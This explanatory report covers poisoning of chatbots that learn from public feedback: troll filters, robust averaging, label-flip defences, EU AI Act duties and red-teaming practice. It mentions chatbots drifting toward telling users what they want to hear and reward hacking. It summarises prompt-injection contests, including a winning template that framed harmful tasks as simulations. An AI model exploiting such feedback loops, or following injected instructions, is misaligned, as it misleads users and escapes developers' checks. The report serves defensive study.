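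OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common security risks in software, publishes one list for applications built on language models, which includes data poisoning and prompt injection, and another for agents, which includes memory and context poisoning (ASI06). Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents* recommends several layers of defence, including records of where each stored note came from and monitoring for agents that defend false beliefs. A team can use this advice to choose a design, but it still has to decide how many false notes it will tolerate and how quickly staff must remove them.

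NIST's taxonomy is the most useful of these for estimating what an attacker can do, because it classifies attacks by the access they need as well as by their goals. On the bus company's chatbot, every account that can rate answers has both query access and some control over the training data.

All these catalogues mainly describe hostile people. Passengers who reward a chatbot for saying they'll catch their train aren't attacking it, so a team could cover every technique in ATLAS and still release a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o had a similar gap. Siva Kumar and colleagues also left reward hacking out of their interviews, because they studied only failures caused by attackers. A team therefore needs cases in which nobody means harm. For example, it could test whether training on passengers' ratings makes the chatbot more optimistic about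 connections than the timetable justifies.

### Practice since 2020

When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, data poisoning got the most votes, with 10, ahead of model theft with 6. The researchers thought Tay's fame might explain this, and a financial technology company mentioned Tay when describing its fear of inappropriate recommendations. But 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning (the paper's introduction gives 25 of 28), and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

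Many security analysts assumed that widely used machine-learning libraries had been hardened against attack, and one organisation that rented its models expected the provider to make them robust. But neither library developers nor a model provider can write the bus company's abuse cases, because they don't know what the number 9 is or which ratings the company uses for training.

The sample was small and contained no start-ups, and 22 of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. These organisations may have been better prepared than average, so the wider industry in 2020 may have been even less prepared.

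There is little evidence about current practice. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) still takes the 28-organisation study as a starting point. It also cites Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 participants and concluded that practitioners had little awareness of security threats because they put functionality first. Van Deursen and Cannegieter write that abuse and misuse cases are still not commonly used in software generally.

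Some large companies now put effort into this problem, which is a sign of progress. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the ATLAS catalogue, including JPMorganChase, Lloyds, Siemens and Verizon Business. Their project also produced code that imitates attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. However, these are the companies most interested in the problem, and contributing to the catalogue doesn't show that they test their own products against it.

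### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make parts of this exercise compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from both its intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The provider must also test the system before release against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The bus company's cap of 1 percentage point is a threshold of this kind.

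Under Article 15 of the Act, the developer of a high-risk system that continues to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, and the commuters who repeated the false claim about the number 9 were part of one. The article also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's weaknesses and, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

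The rule on third parties applies less clearly to feedback poisoning. A passenger who gives a dishonest thumbs-down has permission to use the rating button, so a company could argue that nobody unauthorised was involved. The article's purpose supports the opposite reading, and a cautious developer would plan for both readings.

The EU originally intended these duties to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that gives bus times and most chatbots made for casual conversation would probably not count as high-risk, so a system like Tay could still fall outside both articles.

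### Can anyone foresee abuse?

Microsoft argued after Tay that a company can't fully predict how people will misuse a system without learning from mistakes. OpenAI's later experience with GPT-3, an early large language model, supports this. The company began giving outside developers access to the model in June 2020. It had spent years studying how people might use such models for influence operations, covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and it designed its rules and monitoring largely around the risks it expected.

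OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

OpenAI limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It later ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that draw attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

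OpenAI had predicted a particular form of attack and turned it into a requirement, but its broader expectation that people would use the model to mislead others held up much better. The kinds of abuse were foreseeable, even if their exact form was not. Spammers had long sold dubious medicines by email, and in 2016 some people had enjoyed making the chatbot Tay say racist things. OpenAI had the most trouble predicting how common each kind of abuse would be, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on early likelihood estimates when ranking abuse cases.

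This evidence has limits. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, so nobody outside the company can tell how many involved a kind of abuse no one had considered. The cases also involved customers misusing a model, not attempts to change what the model learned.

Even so, a requirement can cover a whole class of attacks if it limits the damage, whatever method the attacker uses. The bus company's cap on one account applies to a rude name for a station, a false departure time and a joke nobody has thought of yet, whereas a ban on the word "cancelled" would stop only one version of one prank. Testers can check the cap only against the hostile input they choose, and a cleverer attacker might find input that moves the chatbot further. The company will therefore be more confident in a cap that follows from how the system works than in one it has only observed in tests.

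A team can also miss a whole class of attack if it overlooks a way into the system. A designer who listed "what the user types" as the only source of requests would have missed the prefilled links behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons. A list of every way text can reach the input box would probably have included them. Making that list mostly takes patience, because the designers built the routes themselves, but they have to update it whenever they add a feature.

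Sindre and Opdahl recommend repeating the analysis once the team has chosen its defences, since attackers will look for other openings. They also give a reason to keep the old abuse cases. A team may choose a cheap, weak defence because it thinks an attack is unlikely, and someone may later publish instructions for that attack. If the team kept its records, it can find the parts of the design that depended on the old estimate and the stronger defences it rejected as too expensive.

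## How can a system learn from the public without learning from its trolls?

A developer can learn from the situations that hostile users create without accepting their judgment of which answers are good. The best-documented public trial of this approach is BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022. Meta retrained it in batches, not live, and published the result in 2023 as BlenderBot 3x. The public supplied the conversations, including the abusive ones, and most of the ratings, but a smaller set of labels from paid workers was a better guide to which replies were good.

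### What people sent to BlenderBot 3

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the trial's first three and a half months. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier already screening messages on the site had flagged more than 5% of the conversation's messages, and as standard otherwise. They put about 30% of users in the adversarial group, which accounts for 29% of the human messages and 26% of the conversations by the paper's counts.

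Xu and colleagues call the split at 5% "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on it. About 42% of conversations would count as adversarial with a cut-off of 2%, and 47% with a cut-off of 1%. The average conversation had 23 messages, so two flags would put it over 5%, and one flag was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages. The classifier also can't detect intent, so it might flag someone who describes being abused but not someone who politely teaches the bot a lie.

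The two groups behaved differently. Crowdworkers, who are paid by the task, rated 75.4% of human messages good in standard conversations and 45.5% in adversarial ones. Part of that gap comes from how the adversarial group was defined, which was by flagged messages. But people in that group also ignored the bot's last message more often (14.4% of the time, compared with 9.1%), and a wide gap remained at the other two cut-offs.

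Adversarial users' ratings were better than their messages. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of those that users had not rated, compared with 91.7% and 84.8% in standard conversations. A like from an adversarial user therefore still carried some information, and Xu and colleagues think that much of this feedback was genuine. But some feedback rewards bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real log in which a user responds positively to a chatbot's jailbroken replies.

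### How BlenderBot 3x used the data

The team first compared training methods on a small, 3-billion-parameter version of the bot. They scored each method by the share of replies that a reward model classified as good. Training the bot to imitate everything users had typed lowered the score from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave 85.1%, little better than the original bot's 83.3%.

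A reward model worked better because it could label every reply, including the great majority that nobody had rated. Xu and colleagues tried several sources of training data for it and measured how often it agreed with three crowdworkers on replies where all three gave the same verdict.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public ratings | 80.7% |
| Public ratings, without users who seemed unreliable | 82.0% |
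| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and the filtered public ratings | 89.2% |

The public had given about 94,000 ratings and the crowdworkers about 23,000. In a further test, 1,931 crowdworker labels gave 82.5% accuracy, higher than all the public ratings in the training set achieved without them. The comparison favours the crowdworkers because they also decided the correct answers. Even so, a company with a small budget for labels may gain more from a few thousand careful judgments than from many clicks.

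The final reward model learned from crowdworkers' labels, public ratings and existing safety datasets. The team used it to sort the bot's past replies into good and bad. Standard training made the good replies more likely. For the bad ones, the team used Cringe loss, which makes each token in a reply less likely relative to another likely token. This raised the small bot's score to 90.4%, and a second round, in which the team also used the reward model to sort newly written replies, raised it to 94.5%. These scores are weak evidence because they came from the same reward model that guided the training, and the bot could have learned to exploit that model's errors. People therefore had to check the final version.

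The team ran three rounds for the full version, which has 175 billion parameters. They also discarded replies labelled good if the user had written something unsafe during the conversation. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original bot's replies good, and this share rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. Members of the public who talked to the new bot also liked more of its replies (3.47%, up from 2.12%) and disliked slightly fewer (1.40%, down from 1.63%).

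The 94.4% comes from 213 conversations whose earlier messages the team had judged safe, so it measures how the bot treats ordinary users, not trolls. On the most hostile conversations, the small bot's share of safe replies fell slightly, from 64.2% before the good-and-bad training to 59.8% after it.

To fix this, the team took the conversations in which the bot had said something unsafe and replaced its reply with a polite suggestion to change the subject. When they used the same sentence every time, the small bot replied safely in 99.4% of the most hostile conversations, but its general score fell to 39.7% because it changed the subject in harmless conversations too. They then varied the sentence to mention the topic and added harmless conversations in which changing the subject counted as a bad reply. The bot then replied safely in 99.6% of the hostile conversations, and its general score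 returned to 90.4%. The trolls' messages showed where the bot failed, and the developers decided what it should have said instead.

### Helpers and trolls

A company that retrains every night can't pay people to judge everything, so it also needs an automatic way to decide whose ratings to trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared several such methods in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They call honest raters "helpers" and dishonest or careless ones "trolls".

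Researchers took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Helpers kept the correct labels, while trolls changed them in various ways. The researchers then trained a small model on about 200 of these labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. In the tests that compared types of troll, half the users were trolls.

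A filter can assess each label separately or use everything a user has done. For both kinds, the researchers divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeat this until every label has a prediction. The first kind of filter removes labels that differ from their predictions. The second counts these differences for each user and removes users who have too many.

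Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time. A helper with ten labels will disagree with it about once. A troll who reverses 80% of labels will disagree with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

or about seven times in ten. If the company removes anyone with five or more disagreements, it will catch about 98% of these trolls and wrongly remove about one helper in 600. A single disagreement is much weaker evidence, because it may just be one of the model's own mistakes.

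The best filter overall combined the two methods. It removed the worst users completely, then removed individual suspicious labels from everyone else. The table gives the final model's error rate.

| Type of troll | No filter | Filter on single labels | Filter on users and labels | Perfect removal of trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master: does the same, with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
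| Safe: labels everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe: labels everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy: labels 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight: sends only subtly unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from standard trolls. Trolls do some harm even if a company identifies every one of them. Removing them all left an error rate of 8% instead of 4% because the model had only half as much data to learn from.

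None of the filters did better against gaslight trolls than using no filter, and most did worse. These trolls send a kind of message that no helper sends, so the data contains no correctly labelled examples from which to predict the right label. A rare trigger phrase causes the same problem. Ju and colleagues consider gaslight trolls realistic. When a chatbot learns by imitating what people type, nobody labels the messages, so the system in effect treats them all as acceptable.

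The researchers also tried to find bad messages in 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, using 527 labelled messages. Taking a user's other messages into account again worked better than judging each message alone. The test was small, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the filtered messages. They also did not study repeated cycles of learning, so their results can't show whether a filter's mistakes would grow as each new model helped to choose the data for the next.

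### Part-time trolls and majorities

A troll can avoid a filter on users by behaving well most of the time. If someone reverses only 20% of labels, the chance of disagreeing with the prediction in the earlier example falls to

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

Removing everyone with at least five disagreements in ten labels would catch only about 9% of part-time trolls. Longer records make these trolls easier to tell from helpers, but new accounts don't have long records. With 100 labels each, a helper would disagree about 10 times and a part-time troll about 26 times, so removing everyone with 18 or more disagreements would catch nearly all the trolls and about 1% of the helpers.

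Someone who lies 20% of the time also does less damage per account, but only if the lies are spread over many subjects. A prankster could build up trust by honestly rating answers about fares and the airport bus for weeks, then use it to lie only about the number 9 bus. To prevent this, the company would need to measure trust by subject, but most people rate too few answers about any one bus for that.

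If trolls supply most of the labels, the filter can start removing the helpers. In the test with standard trolls, half the users reversed 80% of their labels, so 40% of all labels were wrong. If trolls made up more than 62.5% of users, more than half the labels would be wrong, since $0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. A model trained on them would tend to learn the reversed labels, and the filter would then remove helpers for disagreeing with the model. Ju and colleagues found that the final model already did no better than chance when half the labels were reversed.

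A check against other users' ratings would favour any group with a majority on a single subject, and the number 9 pranksters had one. The company therefore needs a reference that the public can't change, such as the official timetable or a set of answers that its own staff have judged.

### Averages that resist a few bad ratings

Even if a company can't identify its trolls, it can combine ratings in a way that limits their influence. Suppose seven honest passengers give an answer about the number 9 route ratings of 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10 out of ten. Pranksters then give it zeros. The mean is the sum of all the ratings divided by their number, while the median is the middle rating when they are in order, or halfway between the middle two.

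| Number of hostile ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0 |

Three pranksters among ten raters lower the mean by 2.6 points and the median by one. If most raters are pranksters, the median falls to zero, but the mean still reflects some of the honest ratings.

The median also offers less protection when honest people disagree. If three honest passengers rate an answer 2 and four rate it 9, the median is 9. Adding two ratings of 0 is enough to bring it down to 2.

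A language model has to learn from comparisons of many different answers, so its developer can't simply take the median of one list of scores. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the median to this setting. Its method separately estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, expressing each value as a number. It then takes the median of each number across raters and chooses the behaviour that does best under a cautious estimate of those medians.

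They also prove that one dishonest rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater greatly exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The method gives weight to this exaggeration when it combines the raters' preferences, which lets the rater steer the result on things people do care about.

Complete protection against dishonest raters can greatly reduce the benefit a system provides. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. They prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with $k$ raters can provide as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, which implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options, and both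 kinds of rule can ignore what most people want.

Their median method avoids this limit by adding an assumption about the range of possible behaviours and accepting that people may gain a little by lying. It also needs many ratings from each person. One term in its error bound grows in proportion to

$$k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater makes. To stop this term from growing when the number of raters doubles, each person would have to make four times as many comparisons. That may be practical for a paid team. It suits a public chatbot badly, since only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave any ratings at all.

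Another approach is to give each rater a trust weight. If rater $i$ gives a score $r_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the combined score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A company can give less weight to people whose ratings turn out to be wrong. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) takes this approach, partly because using the median rating can fail when raters want the system to adopt the rating they gave. In the paper's model, these raters report what they expect the median to be, and they can all end up agreeing on a number that nobody believes. Weighting people by accuracy rewards honesty, but only if the company eventually finds out which ratings were accurate, which is much easier for bus times than for taste.

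### Training against reversed preferences

Recent work builds resistance to false feedback into preference training itself. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who can reverse up to $K$ of the $N$ comparisons in a training set, so that the worse answer is marked as better. They write that earlier robust methods mostly dealt with random mistakes or changes in the kind of data, not with deliberately chosen reversals.

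Their defence works with DPO, the method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In a simplified kind of model, they can calculate in advance how much damage reversing any given pair would do:

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i \rVert.$$

Here $v_i$ is the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two answers, and $\beta$ is a training setting. Reversing a pair doesn't change $s_i$, so the defender doesn't need to know which comparisons are false. One version removes the $K$ pairs with the highest $s_i$, and a softer version gives them less weight.

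Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have $s_i = 2$ and the rest have $s_i = 0.5$. An attacker who reverses the 50 most damaging pairs can shift the average training signal by up to $50 \times 2 / 1{,}000 = 0.1$. If the defender removes those 50 first, the attacker can reverse only 50 weaker ones, shifting the average by at most $50 \times 0.5 / 950$, or about 0.026.

But removing honest pairs also changes what the model learns. By the paper's general formula, this could shift the signal by up to 0.125 in the example, more than the attack itself. The actual shift could be much smaller, because the formula covers the worst case for what the removed pairs contained. Still, the guarantee alone doesn't show that trimming beats ordinary training, and Yang, Xu and Lai say it does not rank the methods. They report that removing pairs helps most when the attacker concentrates on the damaging pairs.

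They tested the defence on three public preference datasets, mostly with the simplified models and in preliminary experiments with small nonlinear ones, all far simpler than a commercial chatbot. The defender must also guess an upper limit for $K$. The defence assumes that the attacker can only reverse existing comparisons, whereas the hostile raters that Hilel and colleagues studied also chose the prompts. An attacker who can create new examples, such as ones about an obscure bus, has more freedom than this assumption allows.

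Other work in the area is also far from ready to deploy. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) is a theoretical study of systems with several agents, in which an attacker can corrupt a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the data in any way. It cites earlier methods whose worst-case error bound grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so reducing the corrupt share from 4% to 1% would only halve the bound. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports mixed results for one defence, CUBE, which can work well when the attacker uses a writing style as a trigger. It concludes that many known attacks still need new defences.

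### Safeguards along the update loop

Since no single method stops every attack, a developer has to place several safeguards between a user's input and everyone else's chatbot.

| Safeguard | Attack it stops or limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each account | One person who sends many ratings | Active honest users count for less |
| Trust weights | New or repeatedly dishonest accounts | Honest newcomers have little influence |
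| Robust averaging | A hostile minority with extreme ratings | Minority needs can disappear |
| Quarantine before training | A sudden burst of hostile input | The system learns about real changes late |
| Fixed test questions before each update | Damage to answers that the questions cover | Delay, and staff time to keep the questions current |
| Separation of personal from shared learning | One person's input changing a stranger's answers | Each user has to teach the system the same thing |
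| Rollback to an earlier version | Damage that continues after staff discover it | Good updates are lost too |

The first few can be combined. The 50 pranksters supplied 200 ratings about the number 9, against 40 from honest passengers. If the company counts one rating per account on each subject, their share falls from 83% to 56%. If it also gives new accounts a quarter of the normal weight, and the honest passengers all have established accounts, the pranksters' share falls to

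$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{50 \times 0.25 + 40} \approx 24\%.$$

A median would then ignore the pranksters if the honest passengers agreed. But if the honest passengers were new too, the weights would cancel out and the share would go back to 56%. The pranksters could also open their accounts a month early.

Quarantine means holding new data for a while before the system learns from it. During a three-day hold, staff might notice that a subject that normally gets 40 ratings a day has suddenly received 240. But if the number 9 bus really is on diversion for two days, the chatbot won't learn about it until the diversion is over. Urgent facts should therefore reach the chatbot through a source that staff control.

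Shuster and colleagues expected their troll filters for BlenderBot 3 to be imperfect, so they wrote that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations until someone had sufficiently studied how the data affected its safety. Cursor applies the same principle on a much shorter schedule by checking each new version of its coding model before release.

Separating personal from shared learning limits how far any mistake can spread. If a passenger tells the chatbot that she prefers trams, it can use that in her own conversations immediately. The company can require similar input from many unconnected accounts before changing anyone else's answers. This requirement slows shared learning, and a patient group with enough accounts can still meet it.

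Rollback works only if the company has kept earlier versions and recorded which data each one learned from. If staff discover on the tenth night that a false claim entered training on the first, they can restore the version from before the first night's training, but they lose ten nights of useful learning until they clean the data and retrain. Rollback also doesn't help passengers who have already missed their bus because of the false claim.

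### Honest people who look like trolls

Every filter removes some honest data. When Ju and colleagues ran their filters on data from helpers only, the error rate usually rose from 4% to 5% or 6%. Against standard trolls, only 54% of the examples the best filter removed should have been removed. The model still improved a great deal, because in that test losing some honest labels did less harm than keeping the false ones. If trolls are rare, losing honest labels can do more harm.

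Some honest people are much more likely to be removed than others. In the earlier example, a typical helper had about one chance in 600 of reaching five disagreements out of ten. An honest person whose experience differs from most people's, so that the prediction matches her labels only half the time, has a 62% chance of reaching five and being removed. A wheelchair user may be in this position if she gives a thumbs-down to directions that most passengers like because the route has stairs. Taking the median of all ratings would hide hers just as effectively, even though nobody decided to exclude her.

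Safety rules can also discard useful feedback. BlenderBot 3x's developers discarded replies labelled good when the user had written something unsafe, although likes in adversarial conversations were informative. Someone who swears at a chatbot because it keeps getting her bus wrong may be giving accurate feedback.

A filter that rejects users' ratings whenever an automatic judge disagrees could discard the feedback that would have taught the system most. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that models revised with and without users' feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when a model had fixed something only because of the feedback, language models acting as judges often failed to recognise the correct answer and preferred the worse one.

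A company can estimate how many of its rejections are mistakes by having people review a random sample of them. If staff check 200 rejected ratings and find that 60 were honest, about 30% of the rejections are wrong, give or take 6 percentage points. The company should also check the rate separately for groups whose needs differ from the majority's, such as wheelchair users, because a low average can hide a high rate for one group.

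How strictly to filter what the public says depends on the subject. The bus company can reject nearly everything the public tells it about departure times, because it already has the timetable. It should be much slower to reject reports of a broken lift, which passengers often discover first, and could send staff to check.

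## How is a learning system red-teamed, and what does a clean result show?

A developer that has put caps, trust weights and quarantine around its chatbot's update loop still needs to know whether they work. One way to find out is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find failures before others do. With a learning system, the team also has to let the system update and then check whether users who weren't part of the attack get different answers. A clean result is useful, but it shows only that this team, with the effort it made, did not break this version. It falls well short of showing that the system is safe.

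Anthropic and DeepMind published two early studies of this kind on large language models in 2022. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models and released 38,961 of their attempts. DeepMind used one language model to write attacks on another. Both studies are among the six exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compare in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

### From scope to retest

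The team first decides what it will attack and what harm it is looking for. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, suggest asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" for each area of testing. The bus company's abuse cases already contain the answers. The company must also decide how far into the system an attacker could reach. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an attacker might only type messages, or might also plant text in a tool's output or write to memory.

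*FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment method, includes questions for a company whose model learns from product reviews. They cover how easily an attacker could submit a review, whether the company runs A/B tests, and whether it retrains the model from scratch or adjusts the existing one. A model the company keeps adjusting can carry damage from one version to the next, so the team has to monitor it for longer.

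Next, the company chooses the attackers. Its own staff know the system and can start early, but they may share the designers' assumptions. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI brings in outsiders to discover new risks, find ways round safeguards, supply specialist knowledge and give an independent view. For example, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered.

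OpenAI chooses testers to suit the product. Its priorities for GPT-4 included science and cybersecurity, and those for the image generator DALL-E 3 included misinformation and bias. The bus company might invite a daily commuter, a wheelchair user and a moderator who has watched pranks spread on a forum. It should not invite the taxi firm, because testers see the product early and could use what they learn to gain a business advantage.

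What red-team results mean depends on which version of the system testers attack. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what the developer has to guard against, but the findings may be out of date by release. A nearly finished version is closer to what the public will use, though it may lack the live service's monitoring and account bans. Only the live service has all the safeguards, but the public is already using it by the time testers can attack it.

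Testers should also know how the defences work, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recommends. A defence that works only while attackers don't know how it works will fail once somebody figures it out.

Testers record each conversation that went wrong, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why. For agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends recording tool calls and everything the agent reads from or writes to memory. With a learning system, the team should also record which version it attacked and whether the update loop accepted the input. Otherwise the team can't connect a strange answer later with something a tester typed earlier.

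The next step is to decide which attempts succeeded. A program can check a departure time against the timetable, but a person may have to judge whether a remark about a driver amounts to an accusation. Developers often give this job to a language model because it is cheap. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool a judge model like any other model, and checked all their own attacks by hand. Some findings also fall outside the developer's existing rules, so the developer has to decide whether to write new ones.

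The company can't fix everything at once, so it ranks the findings. Suppose one tester gets an obscene poem after 200 tries, while another gets the chatbot to tell strangers that the number 9 bus no longer runs. The company should fix the false claim first, because it reaches other people and outlasts the conversation. The user's intent matters too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) suggests that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user runs into it than when an attacker has worked to produce it.

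At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams fix them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) stresses that somebody must track each fix and check that it hasn't caused a new problem. To retest, the team repeats the original attack and tries variations, since a fix may block only one wording. Successful attacks then become regression tests for every later version. OpenAI expanded its tests for DALL-E 3 by having GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' originals.

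### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every finding in the same five parts, which they call a threat model ontology. The table uses the same parts to describe two of their case studies and the number 9 prank.

| Part | Image generator | Video-processing app | Bus chatbot |
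|---|---|---|---|
| System | A model that draws pictures from text | An AI application and the software around it | The chatbot and its nightly training |
| Actor | An ordinary user | An adversarial user | Fifty pranksters |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Asks for pictures of people at work without giving their gender | Uploads a specially made video file | Send false claims and dishonest ratings |
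| Weakness | Bias in the model | An outdated software component | Few honest ratings about the number 9 |
| Impact | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes | Access to the company's internal resources | Passengers miss their bus |

In the first case, the team asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each request 50 times and labelled the people's genders by hand. One picture of a male boss would have been very weak evidence of how often the system produced them. If 45 of 50 pictures showed a male boss, the true rate would probably lie between 79% and 96%.

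The video application used an old version of a common video tool that had a known flaw, so the developers updated the tool and cut it off from the network. Because the flaw was in the tool rather than the AI model, a team that tested only the model's answers would have missed it.

The actor does not have to be hostile, so the ontology also fits passengers who reward the chatbot for being too optimistic about their connections. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from their work:

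- Start from what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need testing with encoded attacks.
- Try simple attacks first, because real attackers mostly use them. Attacks that need access to a model's parameters are often impractical.
- Don't treat red-teaming as benchmarking. A benchmark measures known harms, while a red team can find new ones.
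- Use automation to cover more ground. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT generates attacks, scores the replies and helps estimate how often a failure occurs.
- Keep people involved. Language models are unreliable judges of specialised subjects, and only a person can say how a reply might feel to someone in distress.
- Expect harms such as bias and offensive content to be widespread but hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what is harmful.
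- Look for ordinary security holes as well as the new ones that language models create.
- Accept that the work never ends. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

These lessons come from experience, not from a controlled comparison of methods, so they can't show how much each practice contributed.

### Experts, programs and crowds

Experts can spend months on a system and recognise harms that other people would miss. Two of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied ran for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and visitors to public events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some, short of time, kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. But experts are expensive, and a small group chosen by the developer may have the same blind spots.

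An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts and learn from the replies. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI trained against other models. The attacker earned a reward when it got a defending model to follow hidden instructions, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task, so each had to improve as the other did.

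Automated attackers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) points out that an attacker can't learn if every attempt fails. If 100 attempts all score zero, training can't favour any of them, and the next 100 will be no better. The paper's solution is to train the attacker on weaker models before stronger ones. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that leaving a whole type of attack out of a test can make a system look too strong, however cleverly the test varies the other types.

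Public contests bring in ideas that neither the developer nor its experts had. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Entrants hid instructions in material such as emails, files and web pages, trying to make an AI agent do something harmful without its reply revealing what it had done. The 464 entrants made 271,588 different attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

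The attack success rate depends on which attempts the organisers count. It was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted for judging, because entrants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit. Attacks on the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but entrants still achieved 13 of the 37 harmful goals (35%) against it at least once.

Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts until the contest ended, so the entrants had not run out of attacks that worked. The successes also depended on a few skilled people. One person contributed all 63 attacks based on a template that presented the task as a simulation. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The contest might have missed it if that person had not taken part.

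Dziemian and colleagues caution that entrants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Entrants also had only one turn with the agent, so the contest didn't test attacks that build up over several turns. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger contest with a similar outcome. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of behaviour the contest targeted.

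In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that more than 500 human contestants together broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Because a scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, the result doesn't show that a typical person beats a program.

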